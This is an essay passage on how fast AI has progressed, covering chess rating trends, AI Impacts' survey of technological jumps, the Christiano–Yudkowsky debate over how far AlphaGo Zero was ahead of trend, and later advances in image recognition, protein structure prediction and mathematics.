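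DeepMind was new to Go competitions, but some of its researchers already had experience with computer Go. Silver had worked on MoGo's methods years earlier. Before the match with Fan Hui, he and Huang had also helped build the network that predicted about 55% of expert moves. The 2016 paper compares variants of one finished program rather than successive versions, so it does not show whether the project progressed steadily before October 2015.

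Other programs partly caught up with AlphaGo. Zen lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun without a handicap in 2016, and in March 2017 Zen's successor and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat the 7 dan professional Ichiriki Ryo. By then DeepMind's methods had been public for more than a year, so these results cannot show when the rest of the field would have reached professional level without AlphaGo.

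## Decades of chess ratings and how often technologies jump

Unlike the records of single projects, long series of ratings can show how fast a whole field was improving, because they also cover programs that never made the news. The best of these series is for chess.

### The Swedish chess ratings

From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against each other and published their Elo ratings. It used standard hardware and slow time limits of two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). The final list, Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, draws on 164,540 games. These are some of the programs that led the list at the end of a year.

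| Year | Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz chess computer | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz chess computer | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 200 MHz PC | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 1200 MHz PC | 2709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1200 MHz PC | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz PC with four cores | 3238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 2.4 GHz PC with four cores | 3221 |
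| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3.6 GHz PC with eight cores | 3502 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for jumps in the top chess program's year-end rating from 1984 to 2018. It finds none that put the rating ten or more years ahead of a linear trend. The largest jump came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points in a single year. It had risen by 1,304 points in the 23 years to 2007, or about 57 a year, so the 2008 rise equaled 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate and came 4.3 years early.

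In 2008, the association moved some programs to new computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and Deep Rybka 3 entered the list. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the effects of these changes. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which is a rough measure of the effect of the new hardware. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded large jumps when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so the program itself was probably responsible for much of the remaining 180 points or so.

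The top rating then hardly changed for five years. By 2012 it was 3221, almost exactly on the trend from 1984 to 2007. The events of 2008 brought several years of progress forward but did not start a period of faster growth.

Deep Blue is not on the list because the association tested commercial programs on ordinary computers. In 1997, the year Kasparov lost, the top rating on the list rose by 81 points, somewhat more than average. Deep Blue's own rating of about 2875 would have been 538 points above the leader of 1996. That would be a jump of about eight years' progress, still below AI Impacts' threshold, and programs on the list did not pass 2875 until 2006. The comparison is very rough because Deep Blue's rating comes from six games against one person. It suggests that IBM's special chips gave Deep Blue a lead of several years over commercial programs, which does not appear in a series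 limited to standard hardware.

The list is also too imprecise to reveal small jumps. The leading programs on the final list have error margins of roughly 25 to 50 points, nearly as much as a normal year's progress. One program lost 24 points after the association added more than 300 games to its record.

### Fifty points a year in chess and a stone a year in Go

Grace combined the Swedish ratings with older estimates and found that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Progress since the 1960s was smooth from year to year, except in the last five years of the data, which include the 2008 jump. Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades. Grace attributed, with much uncertainty, roughly half of the progress in each game to faster hardware.

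The evidence for Go is much weaker. Early programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings, and David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace's readers that estimates from that period were poor. Prize matches against young Go trainees provide some firmer data, but the results improved in steps. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time did not fall for three years.

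Grace's average of one stone a year roughly fits the whole period, but it does not fit most parts of it and also hides the plateau described in the previous section. Go programs rose from 22 kyu in 1978 to 6 dan in 2012, which is 27 grades in 34 years, or 0.8 a year. About eleven of those grades came in the last six years.

Grace gives several other warnings. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the measure, as it does with Go grades and Elo ratings. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. Cases chosen in hindsight can also exaggerate progress. In Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, collections of problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress than regular competitions.

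Some apparent changes are errors in the data. On one of the other chess lists, all the leading programs lost about 200 rating points at the start of 2012. The older versions were still available, so the best available play could not have become worse. The people who ran the list had probably changed their method.

### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

Even a perfect chess series would be only one case. To find out how often technologies jump, AI Impacts examined subjects as different as bridges, explosives and the price of books. The group collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, Discover reported. They then looked for data on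 a measure that each development might have changed, and left out the many suggestions for which they found none.

For each new record with at least two earlier points, they calculated

size of jump = (new value − previous value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the previous value

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses suspension bridges as an example of a jump. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken over 131 years instead of two, which makes it a jump of about 130 years.

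The last term in the formula matters for technologies that stagnate. If a measure doesn't move for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once, the formula gives zero. A burst of progress after a plateau therefore counts as a jump only if it exceeds the progress expected over that time.

Finding the earlier rate of progress takes judgement. The researchers generally assumed that progress was linear or exponential, and chose exponential when in doubt. If progress accelerated, they usually waited for two jumps in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. They also judged which jumps were robust, meaning clear departures from the trend.

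### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 of the 38 (32%) contained a robust jump of more than a century. Ten events caused all of these robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
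| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
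| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) writes that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. They often came with a lasting change of pace. Of the 15 trends with at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. Chess did not follow this pattern in 2008.

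The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress in one technology can cause a real jump in a broader measure. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but this did not improve the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as ships, so all the earlier gains in speed entered the record at once. Similarly, Watson's answers improved for more than a year before it could produce them fast enough to play.

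### Why 32% is a rough upper bound

AI Impacts began its search for jumps with developments that people already suspected. Robust jumps of more than a century should therefore be more common among its 38 trends than among technologies in general, so 32% is best read as a rough upper bound. It is rough because the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Poor records can also hide jumps. For instance, book prices fell sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier prices were too uncertain for AI Impacts to count the fall as robust.

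Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged, mostly from Wikipedia articles, that 12 of them had made a big jump. If a third of these passed AI Impacts' stricter test, 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have made a large robust jump. The one-third figure is a guess, but a reply from AI Impacts gives it some support. The group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would pass, or 10% of the full list. Sempere acknowledges that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

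Both estimates cover a technology's whole recorded history. The chance of a jump in any one year is far smaller. For an average trend that AI Impacts studied, the chance of a large robust jump was about 0.1% per year.

### The argument about AI

AI Impacts uses this history to argue that a large jump on the way to human-level AI is unlikely. It reasons that such jumps are rare in other technologies, and it found no convincing reason to expect more of them in AI, although it calls the question open. When it made this argument, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The larger study found many more, which weakens the claim that jumps are rare.

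One objection is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, in which case progress would jump when someone found it. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple ideas before, yet jumps have been rare. This is a reason to doubt the objection, but it doesn't show that intelligence is an ordinary case. Nuclear weapons depended on a newly discovered physical process, and they produced the largest jump in the table.

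Another objection is that a machine slightly worse than a person may be useless, while one slightly better may take over the job. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and jobs consist of many tasks, so machines overtake people in one task after another rather than all at once. It also argues that if guns suddenly became a hundred times more useful at some threshold bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach it. Bullet speed might then jump, but the value buyers got for their money would not. This argument assumes that people see the threshold in advance, but physicists did not recognise that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already worth spending enormous sums on them.

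AI could also speed up its own development, because better systems can help researchers build still better ones. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common and that very few grow fast enough to dominate everything else. But earlier technologies could not do a growing share of the research that improved them, so their history is weak evidence about this feedback loop. It might make progress accelerate rapidly without any single jump.

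Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AI Impacts writes that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already been trying to improve, would make it expect more such jumps. AlphaGo therefore matters to the general argument as well as to the history of Go.

### From beginner to champion

Chess programs took about 49 years to rise from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957, a program played at about 800 Elo, roughly beginner level. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, passing Kasparov's record rating of 2851. The 800 rating comes from a book that gives no source for it. If the period ends with Deep Blue's win instead, it is 40 years.

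Grace estimates that it took more than 30 years in Go, from some time before 1987 until 2017. AI Impacts also gives more than 30 years for draughts, and about 20 years for programs to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game.

These long periods can still include a very short final stage. A chess program that gains 50 rating points a year takes 41 years to climb from 800 to 2851, but spends only the last five above 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. Its rise will look sudden to people who follow only games against grandmasters.

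The effect is stronger in Go because professional grades are only about a third of a stone apart. Climbing the 36 grades from 30 kyu to amateur 7 dan would take 36 years at Grace's rate of one stone a year. The eight steps from professional 1 dan to 9 dan add up to less than three stones, so a program improving at the same rate would cross the entire professional range in under three years. AlphaGo improved even faster, going from beating a 2 dan professional to beating the best players in fifteen months.

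### How the choice of measure and date changes the result

The Swedish ratings show a ten-year jump if the trend starts in 2003, but not if it starts in 1984. The top rating rose by only 17 points from 2003 to 2005, or 8.5 a year, and then by 94 points in 2006, when Rybka took the lead. That put Rybka ten years ahead of the trend from those two slow years, but less than a year ahead of the trend since 1984. The longer period is more sensible here because it contains much more data. In Go the choice is harder, because the pace changed after the plateau.

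The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used because it had no long series for all ships. But warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that. Korzekwa adds that later data can change which curve seems right. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, steamships could have been improving linearly or exponentially. Later crossings showed that the trend was linear, which made the first flight about 500 years early. A forecaster in 1919 who assumed exponential progress would have calculated a much smaller jump.

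Results also depend on what people measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

One commenter on Sempere's article doubts that such calculations are useful, arguing that with enough archival work researchers can find a smooth curve behind almost any upheaval. The number of coronavirus cases also rose smoothly, but the pandemic did not feel gradual to the people it surprised. This is a fair objection to the idea that smooth progress must be harmless or easy to absorb. But people who follow a smooth curve can see some changes coming. Grace notes that anyone who had watched rockets improve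 faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed of intercontinental weapons would jump once rockets had the range.

AI Impacts' 21 case studies do not include Go. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, using Elo ratings adjusted for hardware.

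## How many years ahead of trend AlphaGo was

The formula that AI Impacts applied to ships and bridges also works for Go programs. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used much the same method in September 2021, in the online discussion where Yudkowsky made his remark about self-driving cars. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo was about five years ahead of trend, then raised his estimate to about ten.

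### Christiano's calculation

Christiano first measured progress in stones. He took Grace's average of one stone a year as the earlier trend and put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. By DeepMind's ratings, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than those programs. Christiano attributed one of those stones to more compute during play and counted the whole gain as four years' progress, so the rate was still about one stone a year. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that AlphaGo, and he concluded that reaching their level was "really just not a big discontinuity".

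He estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. After subtracting three stones for compute, he calculated that it was about six years ahead, then lowered this to five because he suspected that DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the gap.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, so Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo points. He took the earlier rate to be about 200 points a year, slightly less than the 230 points that DeepMind equated with one amateur dan. He put the best self-play system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. (He called the system AlphaZero, the name of a later program, but used AlphaGo Zero's results.) A chart by DeepMind (2017) supports this figure. It has Crazy Stone at about 1,900, almost 3,300 points below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. At 200 points a year, a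 gain of 3,200 points should have taken 16 years, but it took only five:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Christiano then deducted at least two years for better playing hardware. Grace had estimated that a sixfold increase in speed adds about 260 points to a Go program of middling strength, so two years of progress, or 400 points, correspond to hardware about 16 times as fast. He also made a deduction for self-play, which he thought exaggerates rating differences among the strongest programs. A program that trains against itself can become especially good at exploiting weaknesses that its predecessors share, so it may beat them more often than it would beat unrelated opponents of the same strength.

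The deductions left seven to nine years. In a later addition, Christiano raised his overall best guess to ten years and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". He gave no calculation for the increase, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures because the deduction for hardware alone reduces 11 years to nine.

AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only if it is at least ten years, so small changes in the assumptions determine whether AlphaGo Zero qualifies.

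### Most of the lead came after the match with Lee Sedol

The table below applies the same calculation to each version of AlphaGo, using DeepMind's ratings, with 1,900 as the 2012 level and no deductions.

| Version | Points above the 2012 level | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years since 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 1,244 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 1,839 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
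| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 2,958 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3,285 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The three-year lead for AlphaGo Fan is consistent with Brundage's judgement, just before the match with Lee Sedol, that the program was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. Hardware could explain all of that lead. Brundage points out that the smallest version DeepMind tested, with a single graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 points to more than 3,000, a gain equal to about four years of progress at the earlier rate.

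The version that beat Lee was about five years ahead of trend, before any deduction. That is more than Christiano's first calculation suggested, and after switching to Elo he acknowledged that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee's level. Still, more than half of AlphaGo Zero's lead came in the nineteen months after the match, so the milestone that surprised the public was much closer to the trend than the programs that followed it.

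### How much the earlier rate matters

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. At that rate, 3,200 points equal 38 years of progress, and AlphaGo Zero came 33 years early instead of 11.

Most of this disagreement comes from the units. Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's grade from its opponents and handicaps, then converted grades to points with the European Go Federation's table. Amateur grades in that table are 100 points apart, so 84 points a year means 0.84 grades a year. At DeepMind's 230 points per grade, that is about 193 points a year, which is almost the same as Christiano's rate and reduces the 38 years to 17.

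The average also covers a longer period than Christiano had in mind, including the plateau before 2006. It includes AlphaGo itself, which overstates the earlier rate and so makes the jump look smaller. The effect was probably modest, since the rise from 22 kyu in 1978 to 6 dan in 2012, before AlphaGo, averaged 79 points a year on the European scale.

The choice of period matters much more. The next table shows several earlier rates, each converted to DeepMind's scale and applied to the same 3,200-point gap and the same five years.

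| Earlier trend | Elo points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap wins against professionals, 2012–2016 (one stone in four years) | 58 | 51 |
| Grades reached, 1978–2012 (27 grades in 34 years) | 183 | 12 |
| Christiano's estimate | 200 | 11 |
| Grace's average (one stone a year) | 230 | 9 |
| Grades reached, 2006–2012 (about 11 grades in six years) | 422 | 3 |

AlphaGo Zero was only three years early if we extend the fast progress that followed the invention of Monte Carlo tree search, but half a century early if we extend the slower progress after 2012. Both periods are short, and the handicap results come from a few exhibition games. The long-run averages are more sensible and give nine to 12 years before deductions, but Grace warns that the early grades behind them are informed guesses. The data therefore support only a rough estimate of about a decade.

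### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky suspected that stones were a "hindsightful metric", chosen afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap, whatever the difference in stones.

Yudkowsky had a point about the scale. A grade is worth more Elo points near the top, so a curve in stones makes progress there look slower. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, which avoids this problem. Yudkowsky also doubted that the programs of 2012 had reached 5 dan, except perhaps in fast games. If he was right, this would affect the calculation in stones more than the one in Elo, because DeepMind's ratings come from games between programs.

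Christiano also replied that the Go graph predated AlphaGo. Grace's report dates from December 2013, almost two years before the match with Fan Hui, so nobody could have chosen its measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. But the early date doesn't settle which part of the graph to extend, and that choice can change the result from three years to 51.

A week earlier, in comments published by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky had objected more generally that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go. Its technical precursors were incremental, but they would not form a smooth curve on a graph of playing strength. One of his comparisons was the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. He argued that a historian can always find something that changed gradually,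 whether or not it would have helped anyone foresee the result.

The engineering record partly supports this, since scoring rules had done little to improve playing strength before the value network. But other precursors did produce intermediate results. For example, darkforest and Zen rose in rank shortly before AlphaGo became public.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, quotes a related objection from a commenter called Gwern, who argues that a trend line doesn't cause progress. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if someone finds another method in time. Tree search had stagnated, and in 2021 programs that relied on it alone still could not approach human champions. The slowdown after 2012 fits this account. Without a new method, progress would therefore not have continued at 200 points a year, and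 AlphaGo's contribution may have been larger than its lead over the trend suggests.

Christiano accepts that single innovations can produce jumps. He thinks innovations usually start small, and that progress becomes steadier as more people and money enter a field. Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind, so there was more room for a sudden gain.

Chess offers a partial test, because programmers had worked on it much harder than on Go. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a generalised version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *Truth From Zero* (2017), it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or about two years of progress at the long-term rate of 50 points a year. Top chess programs draw most of their games, which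 keeps such leads small, but the contrast with Go is still large. Yudkowsky had guessed, without much confidence, that the curve for chess would also jump when DeepMind's programs arrived. A two-year lead is a small jump, which fits Christiano's explanation better.

### What AlphaGo Zero implied for AI in general

The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano continued one about the future of AI that Yudkowsky had with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected gradual change, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a very rapid rise, which people in the debate called "foom", once researchers began to build human-like systems.

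*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, argued that the new program was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, an AI system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies, so no single laboratory should have been able to get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors with a simpler design and without using centuries of human Go knowledge. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had based much of his case for a rapid rise on AI systems that improve themselves, and he took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that very fast gains were possible even without that.

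A test by Silver and colleagues supports his view that design is important, at least in Go. They trained four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing the older type of network with a residual network, a design that already existed, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. At Christiano's rate, these two changes equaled about six years of progress. However, the four programs were closely related, so their ratings may exaggerate the difference.

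Hanson accepted that design can matter a great deal in a simple tool, but replied that large innovations are rare, since most of the value of new products comes from many small improvements. One firm's product may improve suddenly when its team has a good idea, but a national economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many firms. An AI that could do almost every kind of mental work would resemble an economy in its range of abilities, while a Go program is more like one product. Even a large jump in Go would therefore be weak evidence that one small team could overtake the rest of the world at everything.

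Hanson also noted that computers had long been superhuman at particular tasks, and that very simple methods can sort lists or fit lines to data better than any person. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more useful tool of this kind. He would change his mind if a systematic set of data on software projects showed that some kinds of AI produced unusually large innovations with unusually wide uses.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can create all its own training games. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so although the result favoured his theory more than he had expected, it was not a successful prediction.

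Both were partly right about what AlphaGo Zero showed. A lead of roughly ten years over the earlier trend is good evidence that one well-funded laboratory can get far ahead on a single task, and AlphaZero showed that the method was not limited to Go. But all three of AlphaZero's games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself at little risk. Most work in the economy has none of these features, so Hanson's distinction between narrow and broad abilities still held.

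### The limits of Elo at the top

No match is long enough to distinguish between estimates of very large rating differences. *Truth From Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which means that a champion would win about one game in 5,600. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5,135, slightly below DeepMind's figure, compared with 3,800 for Shin Jinseo, the human champion. That difference implies that he would win about one game in 2,200.

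Even AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol shows only, with 95% confidence, that the older program would win fewer than about 3% of games, which corresponds to a lead of at least 600 Elo points. Larger differences are estimated from chains of comparisons, in which each program plays others close to its own strength. DeepMind's ratings passed one check. AlphaGo Zero finished 327 points ahead of AlphaGo Master in DeepMind's tournament, which allowed five seconds a move, and its 89–11 win over Master in much slower games implies a lead of 363. But both programs used nearly the same design, so the agreement is weak evidence of how they would do against very different opponents.

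Yudkowsky had a related doubt about the claim that AlphaGo Zero had improved by eight stones. He said it would not have surprised him if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones, in which case there may not be room for eight more stones above Lee's level. Christiano's figure of eight stones came from converting Elo points, not from handicap games, so it does not mean that AlphaGo Zero could have given the first AlphaGo eight stones and still had an even chance.

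Giving each player a single rating also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This can fail when C knows a particular weakness of A's, as when Handtalk lost to an amateur who had studied its mistakes. Since AlphaGo, even much stronger programs, which play far above the human level against ordinary opponents, have lost to unusual strategies that lead to positions they misjudge. No set of Elo ratings can describe a program that beats every champion but loses to a weaker player with the right plan. The 3,200 points in Christiano's calculation therefore measure how much better programs became at winning ordinary games, and are a poor guide to how reliably the programs play in unfamiliar positions.

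## Whether image recognition, protein structure and mathematics show the same pattern

Deep Blue, the self-driving car, Watson and AlphaGo are famous partly because they surprised people, which makes them a poor sample of AI progress. In an invented example, 10 of 100 fields of AI contain a jump and the other 90 improve steadily. If 80% of the fields with jumps become famous but only 10% of the steady ones do, the public hears of eight jumps and nine steady successes. Nearly half of the famous cases contain a jump, although only a tenth of all fields do. Any list of famous victories has this bias, and it also leaves out fields where researchers worked for decades and never succeeded.

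Image recognition, protein structure and mathematics all have regular public tests. These reduce the problem of selective reporting, because their organisers publish the results in years with little progress as well as in good years. However, AI did well in all three fields, so the results can show what progress looks like where AI succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

### Image recognition and two years of data

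ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as an error if none of the five was right.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best program's error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%. Networks of this type check every part of an image for the same small patterns, such as edges.

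AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the group's usual method and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers measured error rates on three scales, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than halving one of 2%.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
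|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| One divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

On the first scale, AlexNet made almost four years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year.

The rate of progress before AlexNet comes from a single interval between two contests. If the best program of 2010 had had an error rate of 26.6% instead of 28.2%, the rate of progress would have been 0.8 percentage points a year, and AlexNet would have been almost 11 years ahead of the trend, a moderate jump rather than a small one. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

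The best of the other 2012 entrants had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly higher than the previous year's winner. By that measure, the rest of the field had improved by one percentage point a year since 2010, which put AlexNet almost ten years ahead. AI Impacts' finding is therefore better read as a failure to show a large jump than as evidence that there was none.

The years after 2012 provide firmer evidence. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, which was below the 5.1% scored by the better of two people who tried the test. It fell by about 40% a year, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011. Whatever the size of the 2012 jump, AlexNet started a period of much faster progress, unlike the 2008 jump in chess ratings.

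### Protein structure, the clearest plateau and leap

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, but this often takes months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no team can look up the answer.

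The main score, GDT, compares the predicted position of each amino acid with the measured one:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that places 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the amino acids within the four distances scores 50. CASP's organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

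The hardest targets are proteins that resemble no known structure, so teams have nothing to copy. The best team's median score on these proteins stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a largely new design, raised it to 87 in 2020.

Scores had been so flat that the exact size of the jump depends almost entirely on the rate one assumes for the earlier years. AlphaFold 2 gained about 47 points over the best score of 2016 in four years, which puts it at least ten years ahead of any earlier trend slower than 3.4 points a year. At that rate, the field would have gained 34 points between 2006 and 2016, but it gained ten at most. AlphaFold 2 therefore passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold comfortably, while AlphaGo Zero's result depends on small changes in the assumptions. We cannot tell whether AlphaFold 2 also passes the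 hundred-year threshold, which would require an earlier rate below about 0.45 points a year. Each contest uses different proteins, so the scores are too noisy to measure such a slow rate.

The plateau is less clear in CASP's scores for predicting contacts between amino acids. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain often touch in the folded protein. When one of such a pair changes during evolution, the other often changes too, so programs can predict which pairs touch by comparing related proteins from many species. The best team's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018.

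Contact prediction, an important part of the problem, was already improving two years before AlphaFold entered, thanks to other groups, including Jinbo Xu's in Chicago, which had begun to use deep neural networks for it. The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between amino acids instead of only whether they touched. In 2018 it got the overall shape right for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next best team managed 14. This looks like a strong entry in a field that was already making progress. The GDT score probably rose late because a program needs many correct contacts before it can work out the whole shape.

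AlphaFold 2 is harder to explain in this way. In 2020 its typical error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. The other teams had known the general approach of the first AlphaFold for two years and were still far behind. It is the best example so far of a plateau followed by a real leap, although the plateau had begun to end in 2016. But within eight months, after DeepMind had outlined its method, a group at the University of Washington published a program with nearly the same accuracy.

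### Mathematics from school contests to research

No single test covers the whole record of AI in mathematics, because systems outgrew one after another. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 school competition problems, and the best language model they tried solved 6.9% of them. By late 2024 the best models solved more than 90%, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

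The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. It gives the world's best school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems worked on some for up to three days. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

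Research problems came next. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a program built around the same model, solved nine. Each solved two more than in the previous round. A system based on Kimi K3, an openly available model, solved none.

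AI results on open problems in mathematics became famous within about six months in 2026. In May, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced further results from an internal model, in a set of 722 papers according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

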